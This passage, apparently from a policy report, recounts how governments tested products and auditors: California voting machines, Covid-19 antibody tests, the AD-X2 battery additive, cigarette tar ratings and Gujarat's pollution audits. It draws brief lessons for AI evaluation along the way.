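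ES&S then cooperated. The university contract could no longer cover the work, so the state hired a private consultancy, Freeman, Craft & McGregor Group, which brought in the security firm atsec. These reviewers also reported serious design flaws. On January 2, 2008, five weeks before the primary, Bowen approved the system again with 35 conditions. Los Angeles could use it to print ballot slips and warn voters about mistakes on their ballots, but not to record or count official votes.

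The private testers' severity is informative because ES&S had to pay the reasonable costs of source code review, much as vendors had paid the earlier laboratories. This time, though, the state chose the reviewers and told them what to look for. One case cannot prove that who chooses the reviewers matters more than who pays them, and the earlier laboratories also had a narrower brief.

ES&S had declined to submit another system, a set of optical scanners and ballot-marking devices, but Bowen imposed extra conditions on it anyway. In the California Secretary of State's *Additional Conditions for Use of Election Systems and Software, Inc. Optical Scan* (2007), she reasoned that experts had found serious flaws in every system they studied and that there was no reason to think this one lacked many of the same weaknesses. The order also required ES&S to reimburse counties for the additional audits.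 Her inference is weak evidence about that particular product, but imposing such conditions on companies that refuse a test removes most of the benefit of refusing.

### A laboratory borrowed from universities

Work began three weeks after the May 9 announcement of the university's role. Bowen could move this fast because computer science departments already had the skills and her office already had the legal right to see the machines. Her staff could not have analysed the vendors' code on this scale without the researchers, who needed her office to obtain it on these terms. The arrangement also protected the vendors' commercial interests. The 2008 ES&S order requires the company to hand over its code on demand, but only after the state promises in writing to keep it confidential, on terms the Secretary of State decides.

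Approval conditions also helped keep the systems in use the same as those tested. A vendor could not change an approved system until the Secretary had considered whether the change called for a new examination. If a vendor made unauthorised changes, the state could seek up to $10,000 for each affected machine and bar the vendor from election business in California for up to three years.

Relying on outside researchers has limits. They had other jobs, and when ES&S's system came up for review after the contract's work was done, the state had to find and instruct a new team. Ohio and Florida commissioned their own reviews in the same period, and Balzarotti's group worked for both Ohio and California, which suggests that several governments were drawing on a small pool of specialists. A permanent laboratory would keep its staff and methods between reviews and could test each new version as it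 arrived.

The orders nevertheless outlasted the project that produced them. Bowen's office revised the Diebold and Sequoia conditions in October 2007 and again in 2009, and LegalFina's *Section § 19200* shows that state law still recognised the conditions in later years. According to the California Secretary of State, California now certifies machines to its own standards, which meet or exceed the federal ones, and federal certification is optional. The last approvals for Diebold's former systems ended in August 2019.

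New York's AI testing centre also relies on academic scientists, but the state has not made access to unreleased models a condition of selling them there.

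## Covid-19 antibody tests in 2020: a government testing programme built in weeks

In the spring of 2020, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical products, had to judge more than 200 blood tests for Covid-19 antibodies. It had already let companies sell many of them without a review. A government cancer laboratory began checking the tests five weeks after FDA first allowed those sales, and FDA used the results to help decide which tests could stay on sale.

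### A market opened on the makers' word

Antibodies are proteins the immune system makes in response to an infection. A test for them can suggest that a person has had Covid-19, but it can miss a current infection because the body takes time to produce antibodies. In March 2020 officials wanted the tests mainly to estimate how far the virus had spread, including among people who had never felt ill.

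In an emergency, FDA can issue an emergency use authorization for a new medical product, which requires less evidence than full approval but still involves a review. On March 16, 2020, FDA waived that review for many antibody tests. A company could sell a test if it had validated the test itself, notified FDA, and ensured that test reports carried certain warnings, including that FDA had not reviewed the test. Jeffrey Shuren and Timothy Stenzel, the FDA officials responsible for medical devices and diagnostic tests, described these terms in a 2021 New England Journal of Medicine article, which is excerpted at length in Precision Vaccinations' *U.S. FDA’s Experience with COVID-19 Antibody Tests* (2021).

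To avoid relying on the makers alone, FDA limited the unreviewed tests to laboratories certified for complex work, whose staff could judge a product before using it. Several of these laboratories ran their own checks, according to Shah and Shuren (2020) in *Insight into FDA's Revised Policy on Antibody Tests*. But some companies promoted their tests for diagnosis or home use, and others falsely claimed FDA approval. Some products came to market on falsified data, according to Oakes (2021) in *CDRH officials dissect early-pandemic test guidance missteps*. Shuren and Stenzel also blamed government officials who had promoted the tests as a way to reopen the economy, MedTech Dive reports.

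By February 1, 2021, FDA had removed 225 tests from the list on its website. It had individually authorized only 12 antibody tests when it changed its policy in early May 2020.

### Why a small overstatement matters

Sensitivity is the share of people with antibodies whom a test correctly reports as positive. Specificity is the share of people without antibodies whom it correctly reports as negative. A person with a positive result wants to know something else, namely how likely the result is to be right. This is the positive predictive value, and it also depends on prevalence, the share of people tested who really have antibodies:

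*predictive value = (prevalence × sensitivity) ÷ [prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)]*

Suppose 10,000 people take a test with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and 5% of them have antibodies. The test would be positive for 450 of the 500 people with antibodies and 475 of the 9,500 without them. Only 450 of the 925 positive results, about 49%, would be correct.

If the maker had claimed a specificity of 98%, buyers would have expected 190 false positives and a predictive value of 70%. Overstating specificity by three percentage points would therefore have hidden that about half of positive results were wrong. Overstating sensitivity distorts the predictive value much less. Even if the test found 98% of the people with antibodies, its predictive value would rise only to 51%.

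The same error would distort the population surveys for which FDA had opened the market. In the example, 9.25% of people test positive although only 5% have antibodies. A researcher who knows the test's true specificity can correct the figure to 5%, but one who trusts the claimed 98% would estimate about 8.2%.

A second test can make a positive result more reliable. If it is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent of the first one's, about 94% of people who test positive twice have antibodies. The FDA later published a calculator for one or two tests alongside its *EUA Authorized Serology Test Performance*, but its results are only as reliable as the accuracy figures that a user enters.

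### A panel of 110 blood samples

The Frederick National Laboratory for Cancer Research in Maryland, sponsored by the National Cancer Institute (NCI), worked with FDA and other health agencies to assemble a panel of 110 frozen blood samples whose antibody status it already knew. Thirty came from people with a confirmed infection and contained antibodies. The other 80 dated from before 2020, when the virus was not known to be circulating in the United States. Ten of these came from people with HIV, to check whether that infection caused false positives.

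At least two laboratories had tested each sample for antibodies, according to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *NCI and FNL lead federal effort to evaluate antibody tests for COVID-19*. The evaluators then ran each commercial test on the panel and counted how many of the 30 positives and 80 negatives it got right. If a laboratory test returned a "borderline" result, they counted it as an error.

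The first results date from April 21, 2020. Shuren and Stenzel write that the federal government had never before evaluated tests itself to inform FDA's authorizations. FDA eventually published results for roughly 100 products, including these:

| Test | Sensitivity | Specificity | Predictive value at 5% prevalence | What happened to the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wondfo (April 2020) | 100% | 100% | 100% | Maker withdrew it |
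| Abbott Architect | 90.0% | 100% | 100% | FDA authorized it |
| TBG | 93.3% | 95.0% | 49.6% | FDA authorized it |
| Cellex | 76.7% | 100% | 100% | Maker withdrew it |
| Chembio | 82.1% | 81.2% | 18.7% | FDA revoked its authorization |
| RayBiotech | 70.0% | 57.5% | 8.0% | FDA removed it from the list |
| Nantong Egens | 76.7% | 50.0% | 7.5% | FDA removed it from the list |

RayBiotech and Nantong Egens had been on a list meant for makers that had validated their own tests. Yet the Nantong Egens test gave a positive result for half of the samples without antibodies. If 5% of people had antibodies, a person who tested positive would have had a 7.5% chance of having them, only slightly higher than before the test.

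Cellex's test failed in a different way. It gave no false positives but missed 7 of the 30 positive samples, so a survey using it would underestimate the spread of the virus.

### The test that FDA had already approved

Chembio's case best shows what the laboratory added, because FDA had reviewed the company's data and authorized its test on April 14. A week later, the government's evaluators recorded 15 false positives among the 80 negative samples. A test with a true specificity of 95% would produce at least that many by chance in fewer than one in 10,000 such evaluations.

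Further data from Chembio on April 29 and May 15 did not settle FDA's concerns. On May 22 the agency gave the company three days to show that it could deal with the risk to patients. Chembio responded by raising the device's cut-off for a positive result from 25 to 35, according to FDA's *Revocation of EUA200179* (2020). When Chembio reanalysed the government's results with the new cut-off, specificity rose to 93.5%. But the share of positive samples that the device detected stayed at 82.1%, and its sensitivity to IgG, one of the two types of antibody it looked for, fell from 78.6% to 75.0%.

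FDA replied that the company could not sell a device with a new cut-off without permission, and that the device still performed poorly by the company's own analysis. The agency revoked the authorization on June 16, nine weeks after granting it. This was its first revocation of an authorization for a Covid-19 antibody test, according to *FDA yanks EUA for serology test* (Fulton, 2020).

FDA did not rely on the NCI result alone. It used three evaluations made after the authorization, two of them by independent bodies, and all three showed lower performance than Chembio had reported in its application and on its label (FDA's *Revocation of Authorization of Emergency Use of an In Vitro Diagnostic Device* (2020)). Even so, FDA had authorized the product after reviewing Chembio's paperwork, and tests on actual samples had exposed the problem within days.

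The law also gave FDA a manageable burden of proof. The agency could revoke an authorization once the evidence no longer made it reasonable to believe that the product might be effective and that its benefits outweighed its risks. Like Bowen, FDA did not have to prove that the company had lied.

### Deadlines did most of the removing

In early May 2020 FDA reversed the March policy. Companies now had to apply for an emergency authorization and submit their validation data within 10 business days of notifying FDA that they had validated their test or of the new policy's release, whichever was later. FDA said it would name companies already selling tests that missed the deadline. It also set performance thresholds for the first time. The Chembio letter lists them as 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity for a panel about the size of NCI's, with separate minimums for each type of antibody.

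Government testing contributed to the change. Shah and Shuren cite independent evidence that a worrying number of tests performed poorly, although NCI had shared results for only 13 kits by then. Their other reasons include false marketing and the arrival of authorized alternatives.

By February 1, 2021, FDA had removed the 225 listings, sent 15 warning letters and placed 88 firms on import alert, which allows border officials to hold a firm's shipments. In June 2020, it had also told laboratories and healthcare providers to stop using the tests it had removed, according to CDC's *Lab Alert* (2020).

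The published results include only about 50 of the 225 products that FDA removed or their makers withdrew, so most apparently left the list without a government test. FDA could remove a product because its maker had not applied for authorization in a reasonable time. Some of the products that left had done well in the laboratory. Wondfo's test made no errors in April, and PCL's test, which FDA removed, found 29 of 30 positives and gave no false positives.

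The filing deadline made companies produce the evidence, which cost the government much less than testing every product itself. Companies took a greater risk in submitting inflated figures because the government might check them, but the published record does not show how many withdrew a weak product for that reason.

The cancer laboratory had no power to stop sales. Without FDA's authority over authorizations, marketing and imports, its results would only have been advice to buyers. That advice would have had some value, since the buyers were supposed to be expert laboratories, but the March policy had already relied on their judgement.

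### What 110 samples could not show

The panel could identify very bad tests but could not reliably detect the small overstatements of specificity that matter at low prevalence. A test with a true specificity of 95% has nearly a one-in-four chance of making two errors or fewer on 80 negative samples, which would give it a measured specificity of at least 97.5%. Even a perfect score on the negatives is compatible with a true specificity of about 95.4%, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval that FDA reports. The predictive values in the table are therefore uncertain too. The 49.6% for TBG's test has an interval from 25.4% to 72.5%.

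In June 2020, a test from Jiangsu Well Biotech gave 5 false positives on 80 negative samples, a specificity of 93.8%, which was below FDA's threshold. In September, the laboratory tried the same production lot on a different panel and found no false positives, which brought the combined specificity to 94.8%. For larger samples, FDA accepted 93% or higher if the confidence interval was narrow enough. The combined result qualified, and FDA authorized the test. Repeating a close result is sensible, but a regulator that repeats only the failures gives weak products a second chance to pass by luck. The same risk applies to AI evaluations that use few test questions.

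The FDA also warned that the samples were not random and might not represent real patients. The panel contained only serum and plasma, so the evaluators could not tell how well a test worked on finger-prick blood. Because all the positive samples contained both main types of antibody, they also could not confirm that a test detected each one separately.

The thresholds were lenient. A test that only just met them, like the one in the worked example, would have a predictive value of 49% at 5% prevalence. According to Quartz, some immunologists warned at the time that the new criteria were too lax to keep out bad tests. Enforcing a stricter specificity threshold would have required a larger panel, and suitable samples were scarce.

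### The case for testing after products go on sale

The programme was fast for three reasons. The makers' central claim was simple and measurable, since each sample either contained antibodies or did not. Evaluators could reuse the same panel for each product, which made the results comparable. The government also already had a laboratory with suitable staff and equipment, and the laboratory did not have to collect all the material itself. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases and the Mount Sinai Health System in New York were among those that supplied reference samples and other materials, according to The Cancer Letter's *FDA publicly shares antibody test performance data from kits*.

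In March 2020 the government could not have tested the products before they went on sale, because it had no panel. Waiting for one would have delayed good tests as well as bad ones. Fast testing after products go on sale limits how long a bad one stays in use, and it can catch errors that a review of company data misses, as it did with Chembio.

Shuren and Stenzel nevertheless concluded that the March policy was "flawed" and that FDA should not have allowed any sales without authorization. That conclusion seems right for this case, because FDA could have demanded the makers' data in March and still had the laboratory check the products later. People who received false results before a test came off the market may never have learned of the mistake. Shuren and Stenzel also recommended that the government build its capacity to evaluate tests before the next outbreak, so that independent checks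 could start quickly.

Testing after release is also a weaker safeguard when a regulator cannot withdraw the product. The FDA could stop sales of a test kit and tell laboratories not to use the kits they had. An AI company can cut off access to a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall one that users have downloaded.

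## Government laboratories whose results did not bind: a battery additive and cigarettes

In 1956 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices false advertising in the United States, had to decide whether a powder called AD-X2 made batteries last longer. A government laboratory had tested the powder repeatedly and found that it did nothing. The FTC accepted that the tests were sound but still dismissed the case against the seller. In 1967 the FTC opened its own laboratory to measure the tar and nicotine in cigarettes. Cigarette companies put the official figures in their advertisements for decades, although they were a poor measure of what smokers inhaled.

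### A powder made of two cheap salts

The National Bureau of Standards, the federal laboratory now called NIST, began testing battery additives in 1919 and never found one that helped, according to *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, a chapter of NIST's official history. The additive AD-X2 went on sale in 1947. Jess Ritchie, a former bulldozer operator, had developed it with Merle Randall, a well-known chemist from the University of California. The Bureau found that it was about 47% magnesium sulfate and 43% sodium sulfate, essentially Epsom salts and Glauber's salts with much of the water removed.

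A lead-acid battery produces current by turning the material on its plates into lead sulfate, and charging reverses the reaction. If a battery stands discharged for too long, the sulfate grows into hard crystals and the battery becomes weak and difficult to recharge. Ritchie claimed that AD-X2 prevented or reversed this hardening, known as sulfation. But slow charging can also revive a sulfated battery, and the directions for AD-X2 told customers to charge at a low current. A customer whose battery worked after following them could not tell whether the powder or the charging had revived it.

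The Bureau separated the two effects by leaving some cells untreated. A typical car battery had three cells with the same history, so the testers could put the powder in one or two of them and charge all three together. Between March 1952 and May 1953 they tested AD-X2 on 126 batteries, old and new. They found no significant benefit in capacity, temperature, water loss or anything else they measured. Ritchie complained that earlier testers had not followed his procedure, so in 1952 the Bureau used a test Randall had designed and got the same result. Allen Astin, then acting director, supervised a test that spring, according to APS News' *This Month in Physics History* (2024).

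The Bureau handled the dispute less well than it handled the measurements. Its policy was to test branded products only for other government agencies and never to name them in its publications, so it refused Ritchie's early requests. The head of its battery section nevertheless tested AD-X2 on two batteries in January 1949, and five months later he was still writing letters that implied he had not. In 1950 the Bureau let the National Better Business Bureau, a private, business-funded organisation, publish the negative finding with the product's name. Battery manufacturers had also complained to the FTC about Ritchie's dealers, who sold reconditioned batteries cheaply. Ritchie could plausibly present himself as a small businessman under attack from the government and his larger competitors. Newsweek ran a favourable article, and his sales rose sharply.

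After the Bureau published a full report on battery additives in January 1951, sales of the additive fell from $75,000 in the first quarter to $40,000 in the last. Published results can hurt a product's sales without a legal order, but they did not remove this additive from the market.

Careless record-keeping also delayed the legal cases. The FTC asked for tests in 1950 and had to ask again in 1952 because the Bureau had not used the FTC's samples. The Post Office, which was preparing a fraud case, had to request a second round of tests because the Bureau's first report did not make clear which samples it had tested. Neither mistake affected the chemistry, but a laboratory has to prove which samples it tested if its findings are to withstand a legal challenge.

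### The Commerce Secretary removes the director

Ritchie asked his distributors to write to their senators. In the second half of 1951, 28 senators and one congressman contacted the Bureau about AD-X2. The Post Office went ahead with its case and in February 1953 issued a fraud order, which stopped the company from receiving mail. The Post Office soon suspended the order at the request of the Commerce Department, the Bureau's parent agency.

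In March the new Commerce Secretary, Sinclair Weeks, forced Astin out. Weeks said the Bureau had not been "sufficiently objective", according to Time's *The Alchemy of Batteries*. In *Acid Test*, the historian Joseph Martin writes that Weeks regarded the Bureau's finding as an attack on small business and wanted friendlier leadership there. The Bureau's dealings with the Better Business Bureau gave the charge of bias some basis, but did not affect whether treated cells outperformed untreated ones.

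History Today's *AD-X2* recounts that on April 3 the Bureau's employees found two dozen carnations at the gates, with a card in memory of Astin and the Bureau's traditions. Many employees threatened to resign, and dozens of scientific organisations condemned Astin's dismissal. Weeks backed down, and Astin returned to his job, which he held until 1969. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences reviewed the Bureau's work on AD-X2 and agreed that the product had no merit.

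The protest saved Astin's job but did not revive the fraud order, which the Post Office dropped. A charge of fraud also depends on what the seller believed, which battery tests cannot show. NIST's history suggests that Ritchie probably expected the Bureau to confirm his claims.

Before Weeks, Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace had also overruled the Bureau about a product. In 1942 the Bureau tested a waterproofing paint called Aquella and rated two of four painted walls "excellent" after a single summer. After further tests in 1943, it rated none excellent and one poor. New York City's building authorities published only the first report and approved the paint, and two magazines printed articles praising it. The Bureau's director, Edward Condon, wrote a letter correcting the articles, and the Bureau sent copies to more than 20,000 people who asked about the paint. The governor of Georgia then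 complained on behalf of people who wanted to sell Aquella. Wallace retracted Condon's letter in 1946, although nobody had questioned the Bureau's technical results.

Tests for regulators were a tiny part of the Bureau's work, costing about $25,000 in 1952, or 0.05% of its budget. But the director temporarily lost his job over the AD-X2 affair, which also contributed to the transfer of 2,000 staff to new military laboratories. The head of a large scientific agency has a reason to avoid such tests if a few of them can endanger the rest of its work. The Bureau, now called NIST, is still part of the Commerce Department and houses CAISI.

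### Why the FTC dismissed its own case

The FTC issued its complaint against Ritchie's company, Pioneers, in March 1954, after Astin's reinstatement. This case was simpler than the Post Office's because it depended on whether the advertising was true, regardless of what Ritchie believed. The FTC's lawyers had to prove by the greater weight of the evidence that it was false. A hearing examiner, William Pack, heard the witnesses and made the first decision.

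Pack had six sets of laboratory tests to consider, and he describes them all in the FTC's *In the Matter of Pioneers, Inc., et al* (1956).

| Tester | Who asked for the tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| National Bureau of Standards | Federal agencies and a congressional committee | No significant benefit in ten tests |
| Reginald Dean, private laboratory | Consumers Research | No significant difference in 14 cells |
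| William Hand, battery maker | Nobody; a customer had asked him about AD-X2 | No difference in three new batteries |
| T. P. Dirkse, Calvin College | Pioneers | No appreciable difference in 23 batteries |
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) | Senate small business committee | Treated cells had more capacity, lost less liquid and ran 2 to 5°F cooler |
| United States Testing Company | Pioneers | AD-X2 was effective, after tests on 50 batteries |

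Pack found the Bureau's tests well designed, rejected the company's accusations of bias and concluded that the scientific evidence as a whole favoured the government. The main difficulty was the MIT report, which described real differences between treated and untreated cells but said that only field tests could establish the product's worth. One MIT chemist wrote that he could not say whether the effect did a battery any good in normal use.

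Pack then considered the testimony of users. Eleven testified for the government that AD-X2 had not helped, but at least three of them had not followed the directions, and another ordered more of the powder after testifying. About 45 users testified for Pioneers, including Gillette's chief electrical engineer, the maintenance heads of city bus lines and the foreman of an Army battery shop. Together they had treated thousands of batteries, and they said the powder had saved money and revived batteries they were about to throw away. Pack admitted that most had kept no untreated batteries for comparison and few adequate records. But he considered them practical experts, and because the scientists disagreed, he thought their experience especially helpful. He concluded that the government had not met its burden of proof, and the FTC upheld his decision.

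Pack gave the users too much weight. All forty-five witnesses were likely to make the same error. If they followed the directions, they charged their batteries slowly, and slow charging can revive a battery without any powder. Because they could not separate the two effects, their combined testimony was little better than that of one user. A large number of witnesses helps when their errors are independent and tend to cancel out. Pioneers had also chosen the witnesses, and it had no reason to call dissatisfied customers.

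But the government's case had a gap. The Bureau ran no field tests of its own, and the FTC's experts argued that none were necessary. MIT disagreed, and according to the battery industry's own service manual, a laboratory could not reproduce conditions in a car. A trial in which a bus company treated half of its batteries and maintained them all in the same way would have answered the objection. The Army had already run a similar trial on 200 batteries, some of them untreated, and found no benefit. The Bureau cited the Army trial in its 1951 report, but neither Pack nor the FTC mentioned it when explaining the decision.

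The FTC could win cases of this kind. In 1953, after eight years of proceedings in which Bureau staff testified as experts, it ordered the sellers of Aquella to stop making several of their claims. In 1973 it issued an order against the seller of another battery additive, VX-6. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of National Dynamics Corporation, et al* (1973), the violations included misrepresenting the results of scientific tests and making earnings claims without adequate records. Such charges are easier to prove than that a powder doesn't work, because officials can compare a company's claims with its records.

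### A machine that smokes every cigarette the same way

In the 1950s cigarette companies advertised their tar levels using whatever test they liked, so smokers could not compare the claims. The companies agreed in 1960 to stop making them. In 1966 the FTC let them advertise tar and nicotine figures again, provided the figures came from a standard procedure called the Cambridge Filter Method and the advertisements made no health claims. Health officials believed at the time that cigarettes with less tar were less harmful. According to C. Lee Peeler's *Cigarette Testing and the Federal Trade Commission*, an account by the agency's staff, the FTC's laboratory began testing in 1967. In 1970 most of the major companies agreed to print the official ratings in their advertisements, avoiding a rule that would have required it.

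A machine took a 35-millilitre, two-second puff once a minute until the cigarette had burned down to a set length. The FTC said in 1967 that no two people smoke in the same way and that the test was meant to compare brands.

This is a reasonable defence of a fixed test, and a little algebra shows when it holds. Let *r* be a cigarette's tar rating from the machine and *k* a measure of how intensively a person smokes it compared with the machine. The smoker then takes in roughly

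*tar inhaled = r × k.*

A heavy smoker with a *k* of 1.5 gets 18 milligrams from a cigarette rated at 12, and would get 9 from one rated at 6. The machine understates both amounts but correctly shows that the second cigarette delivers half as much. An error in *k* therefore doesn't affect the comparison, as long as the error is the same for every brand.

It was not the same. Manufacturers could lower a rating by punching tiny holes around the filter, which diluted each puff with air. The machine kept taking the same puffs and recorded less tar. Smokers who wanted their usual dose of nicotine took bigger, deeper or more frequent puffs, and some covered the holes with their lips or fingers. When *k* rises as *r* falls, a lower rating no longer means less tar. In the example, a smoker who switches to the weaker cigarette and doubles *k* to 3 still inhales 18 milligrams.

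The average cigarette sold in 1954 had a tar rating of 37 milligrams. By 1981, cigarettes rated at 15 or less made up more than half the market. Much of this drop may have been a real improvement, since some filters trap tar before it reaches the smoker, but the ratings could not show how much. An AI developer can similarly raise a model's score on a published set of test questions without making the model safer for its users.

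### Barclay

Brown & Williamson's Barclay cigarette, which received a rating of 1 milligram in 1981, was the clearest example of the problem. Its filter had channels, rather than holes, that carried air directly into the smoker's mouth. Competitors complained that the channels stayed open in the machine but that a smoker's lips crushed or covered them. Volkswagen's cars later used software to recognise a test, but Barclay needed none because the machine's holder and a human mouth gripped the filter differently.

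The FTC agreed that its method did not measure Barclay accurately. It revoked the rating and, using tests by independent consultants, estimated that the correct rating was between 3 and 7 milligrams of tar. When Brown & Williamson kept advertising 1 milligram, the FTC sued. The company replied that smokers compensate with every low-tar brand, and that the whole rating system was therefore deceptive.

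The court sided with the FTC in 1983. It held that the system was meant only to show how much tar a smoker would get from two cigarettes smoked "in the same manner", and that the company had not shown a better method was feasible. An appeals court upheld part of the ruling in 1985 and sent the rest back. The decision made sense for Barclay, which delivered too much tar even when a person smoked it like other brands. But Brown & Williamson's argument, though self-serving, was right about the larger problem, because people did not smoke different brands in the same way.

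The FTC asked for comments on how to deal with compensation. The American Lung Association and the American Cancer Society wanted research into what smokers took in, followed by tests of every brand under a range of realistic conditions. Because every brand would have faced the same conditions, the FTC could still have compared brands without keeping a single style of puffing. Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds and American Brands replied that compensation was irrelevant to the test. Brown & Williamson proposed replacing exact figures with broad bands, such as low and medium tar. Two competitors objected that manufacturers would then design cigarettes to fall just below the top of each band.

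The FTC changed nothing. Peeler notes that some evidence at the time linked lower tar to fewer lung cancer deaths, so abandoning the ratings without a replacement seemed premature. A long series of consistent figures is also useful, but it makes a bad test harder to replace. In 1978 the FTC had declined to change how far the machine's holder covered the filter, partly because new results would not have been comparable with old ones.

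### The industry takes over, and the FTC withdraws

In 1987 the FTC closed its laboratory, mainly to save money. The Tobacco Institute Testing Laboratory, which the industry ran, took over the testing and used the same method. The FTC still had to approve significant changes to the procedure. The FTC's contractor could make unannounced visits, had almost unrestricted access and checked the data for consistency from year to year.

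This apparent loss of independence probably made little difference to the main problem, which lay in the method the FTC itself had prescribed.

The FTC asked for outside scientific help in 1994 and proposed changes to the test in 1997. The companies defended the existing method, while public health agencies asked the FTC to wait for a broader review. In 2001 a National Cancer Institute panel concluded that 50 years of changes in cigarette design had brought no apparent benefit to public health. The FTC withdrew its 1966 guidance in November 2008, more than two decades after it had recognised the effect of compensation.

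The delay arose partly because the FTC lacked the specialised expertise to design and evaluate scientific tests, as it admitted in its notice in the Federal Register (2008). It had run the smoking machine for 20 years, but it needed other agencies to tell it what should replace the machine. CARB's engineers, by contrast, could write a new test when Volkswagen's explanations stopped making sense. The cigarette companies also withheld relevant research from the FTC, according to Jon Leibowitz, one of its commissioners. He wrote that decades-old industry research had shown that lower ratings did not mean less smoke inhaled.

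The four main manufacturers opposed the withdrawal. Philip Morris warned that without a single method, companies would again advertise figures that nobody could compare. The risk was real, since this had happened in the 1950s. But a common scale helps consumers only if its rankings are related to what they want to know. The FTC had by then concluded that the ratings were "confusing at best", and several commenters cited research that had found no meaningful difference in exposure between smokers of light and regular cigarettes.

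The FTC made opposite mistakes about laboratory tests. With AD-X2 it let uncontrolled reports from users outweigh careful experiments, and with cigarettes it relied for decades on a test that did not reflect how people smoked. Controlled measurements in real use would have helped in both cases. The Bureau's finding was still true and publicly available after the FTC dismissed the AD-X2 case, but the cigarette ratings did harm because companies could present a misleading number as the government's own.

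Advertisements gave the tar figures "by FTC Method" even while the FTC was warning consumers not to trust those figures. In a 2008 Supreme Court brief, Philip Morris defended itself against smokers' claims by saying the FTC had required it to disclose the ratings and had authorised words such as "light". The FTC had done neither, according to Leibowitz's statement in the Federal Register. When the FTC withdrew the guidance, it also told companies to stop using its name.

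## Auditors paid by the firms they inspect: the Gujarat experiment and the AI audit laws

A government can license private auditors and make companies use them, rather than run a laboratory itself. California's voting-machine vendors paid the laboratories that passed their products, but that case doesn't reveal how much the payment mattered. An experiment in Gujarat, India, provides much better evidence. In 2009 and 2010, economists and the state's pollution regulator changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked at about half of 473 factories, and false reports of compliance fell by about 80%.

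### An audit cheaper than its measurements

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulates about 20,000 plants. In 1996 the state's High Court, responding to complaints that inspections were not enforcing pollution limits, ordered plants with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit. The plant hires and pays the auditor, who visits in three seasons each year, measures the pollution, and sends a report to the plant and the Board.

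*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes audit rules that looked strict. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the Board could strike off an auditor who filed inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while taking and analysing the samples at a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently skipped some of the measurements. The Board thought the reports too inaccurate to use for enforcement and gave them little more than a formal review.

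### Four changes at once

The researchers randomly selected plants for a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would check.
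- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To score an auditor, the researchers calculated for each pollutant

*error = (auditor's reading − repeat reading) ÷ standard deviation of the repeat readings*

and then averaged the errors, giving water and air pollution equal weight. Emissions vary from day to day, so even an honest auditor will not match the repeat reading exactly. But honest differences go in both directions and tend to cancel out, while an auditor who regularly understates pollution ends up with a clearly negative score.

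Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had readings repeated at some plants still under the old system, without having told the plants' auditors to expect this. They could then compare reported with actual pollution under both systems.

### More honest reports and less pollution

The legal limit for particles in a plant's boiler exhaust was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded it, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Most of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would show compliance without attracting attention.

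| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings just below the limit (75–100% of it), according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| The same, according to repeat measurements | 19% | 14% |
| False reports of compliance, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 in the second year. The share of readings these firms reported as compliant was about 18 percentage points lower under the new rules than under the old ones. The reform therefore changed how auditors behaved and did not merely attract more honest ones. The table also shows that some false reporting continued.

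About six months after the last audits, pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants in the new system than at those in the comparison group. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the result. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the average reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had good evidence that the extreme readings were real.

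The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts and many of them still exceeded the limit. The Board's penalties probably explain this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when its inspectors found a plant at up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when they found one above ten times the limit. Plants responded to honest audits where they had reason to fear the Board, as Becker's model predicts, since the effect of detection depends on the penalty that follows. The Board was also unusually willing to act, and had disconnected the utilities of about one in ten of the plants in the year before the experiment.

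The researchers estimated the cost of the new system at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300, but called these numbers "far from definitive". Their estimate of the harm from pollution, in particular, relies on strong assumptions.

### What the experiment cannot separate

The sample was too small to test the four changes one at a time, so the experiment shows that the package worked but not which parts were necessary. The timing of the accuracy bonuses gives some evidence about pay. Reported pollution at plants in the new system fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began. The researchers attribute the jump to more honest reporting. But all these plants got the bonuses at the same time, so something else that changed at the start of the year could have contributed.

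The evidence for the repeat measurements is weaker. Under the old system, auditors became more accurate after the colleges rechecked one of their clients, probably because they realised it could happen again.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the four changes depend on each other. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency brings in business even when someone rechecks a few readings. If nobody rechecks, an auditor can keep a higher fee without doing the work, or sell the plant a clean report. Random assignment does little if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements. This reasoning is convincing, but the experiment did not test it. A government that copies only one of the changes can't assume it will get Gujarat's results.

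The experiment also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the colleges might have started to collude with the auditors. Auditors under both systems arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its pollution controls only on the day of the visit. Even an honest auditor would then have reported a misleadingly low pollution figure.

### Twice as many inspections, little more compliance

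Alongside the first experiment, the same researchers ran a second on the state's own inspections (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*). They doubled the inspection rate for some plants, with the extra visits assigned at random, and compliance rose only slightly.

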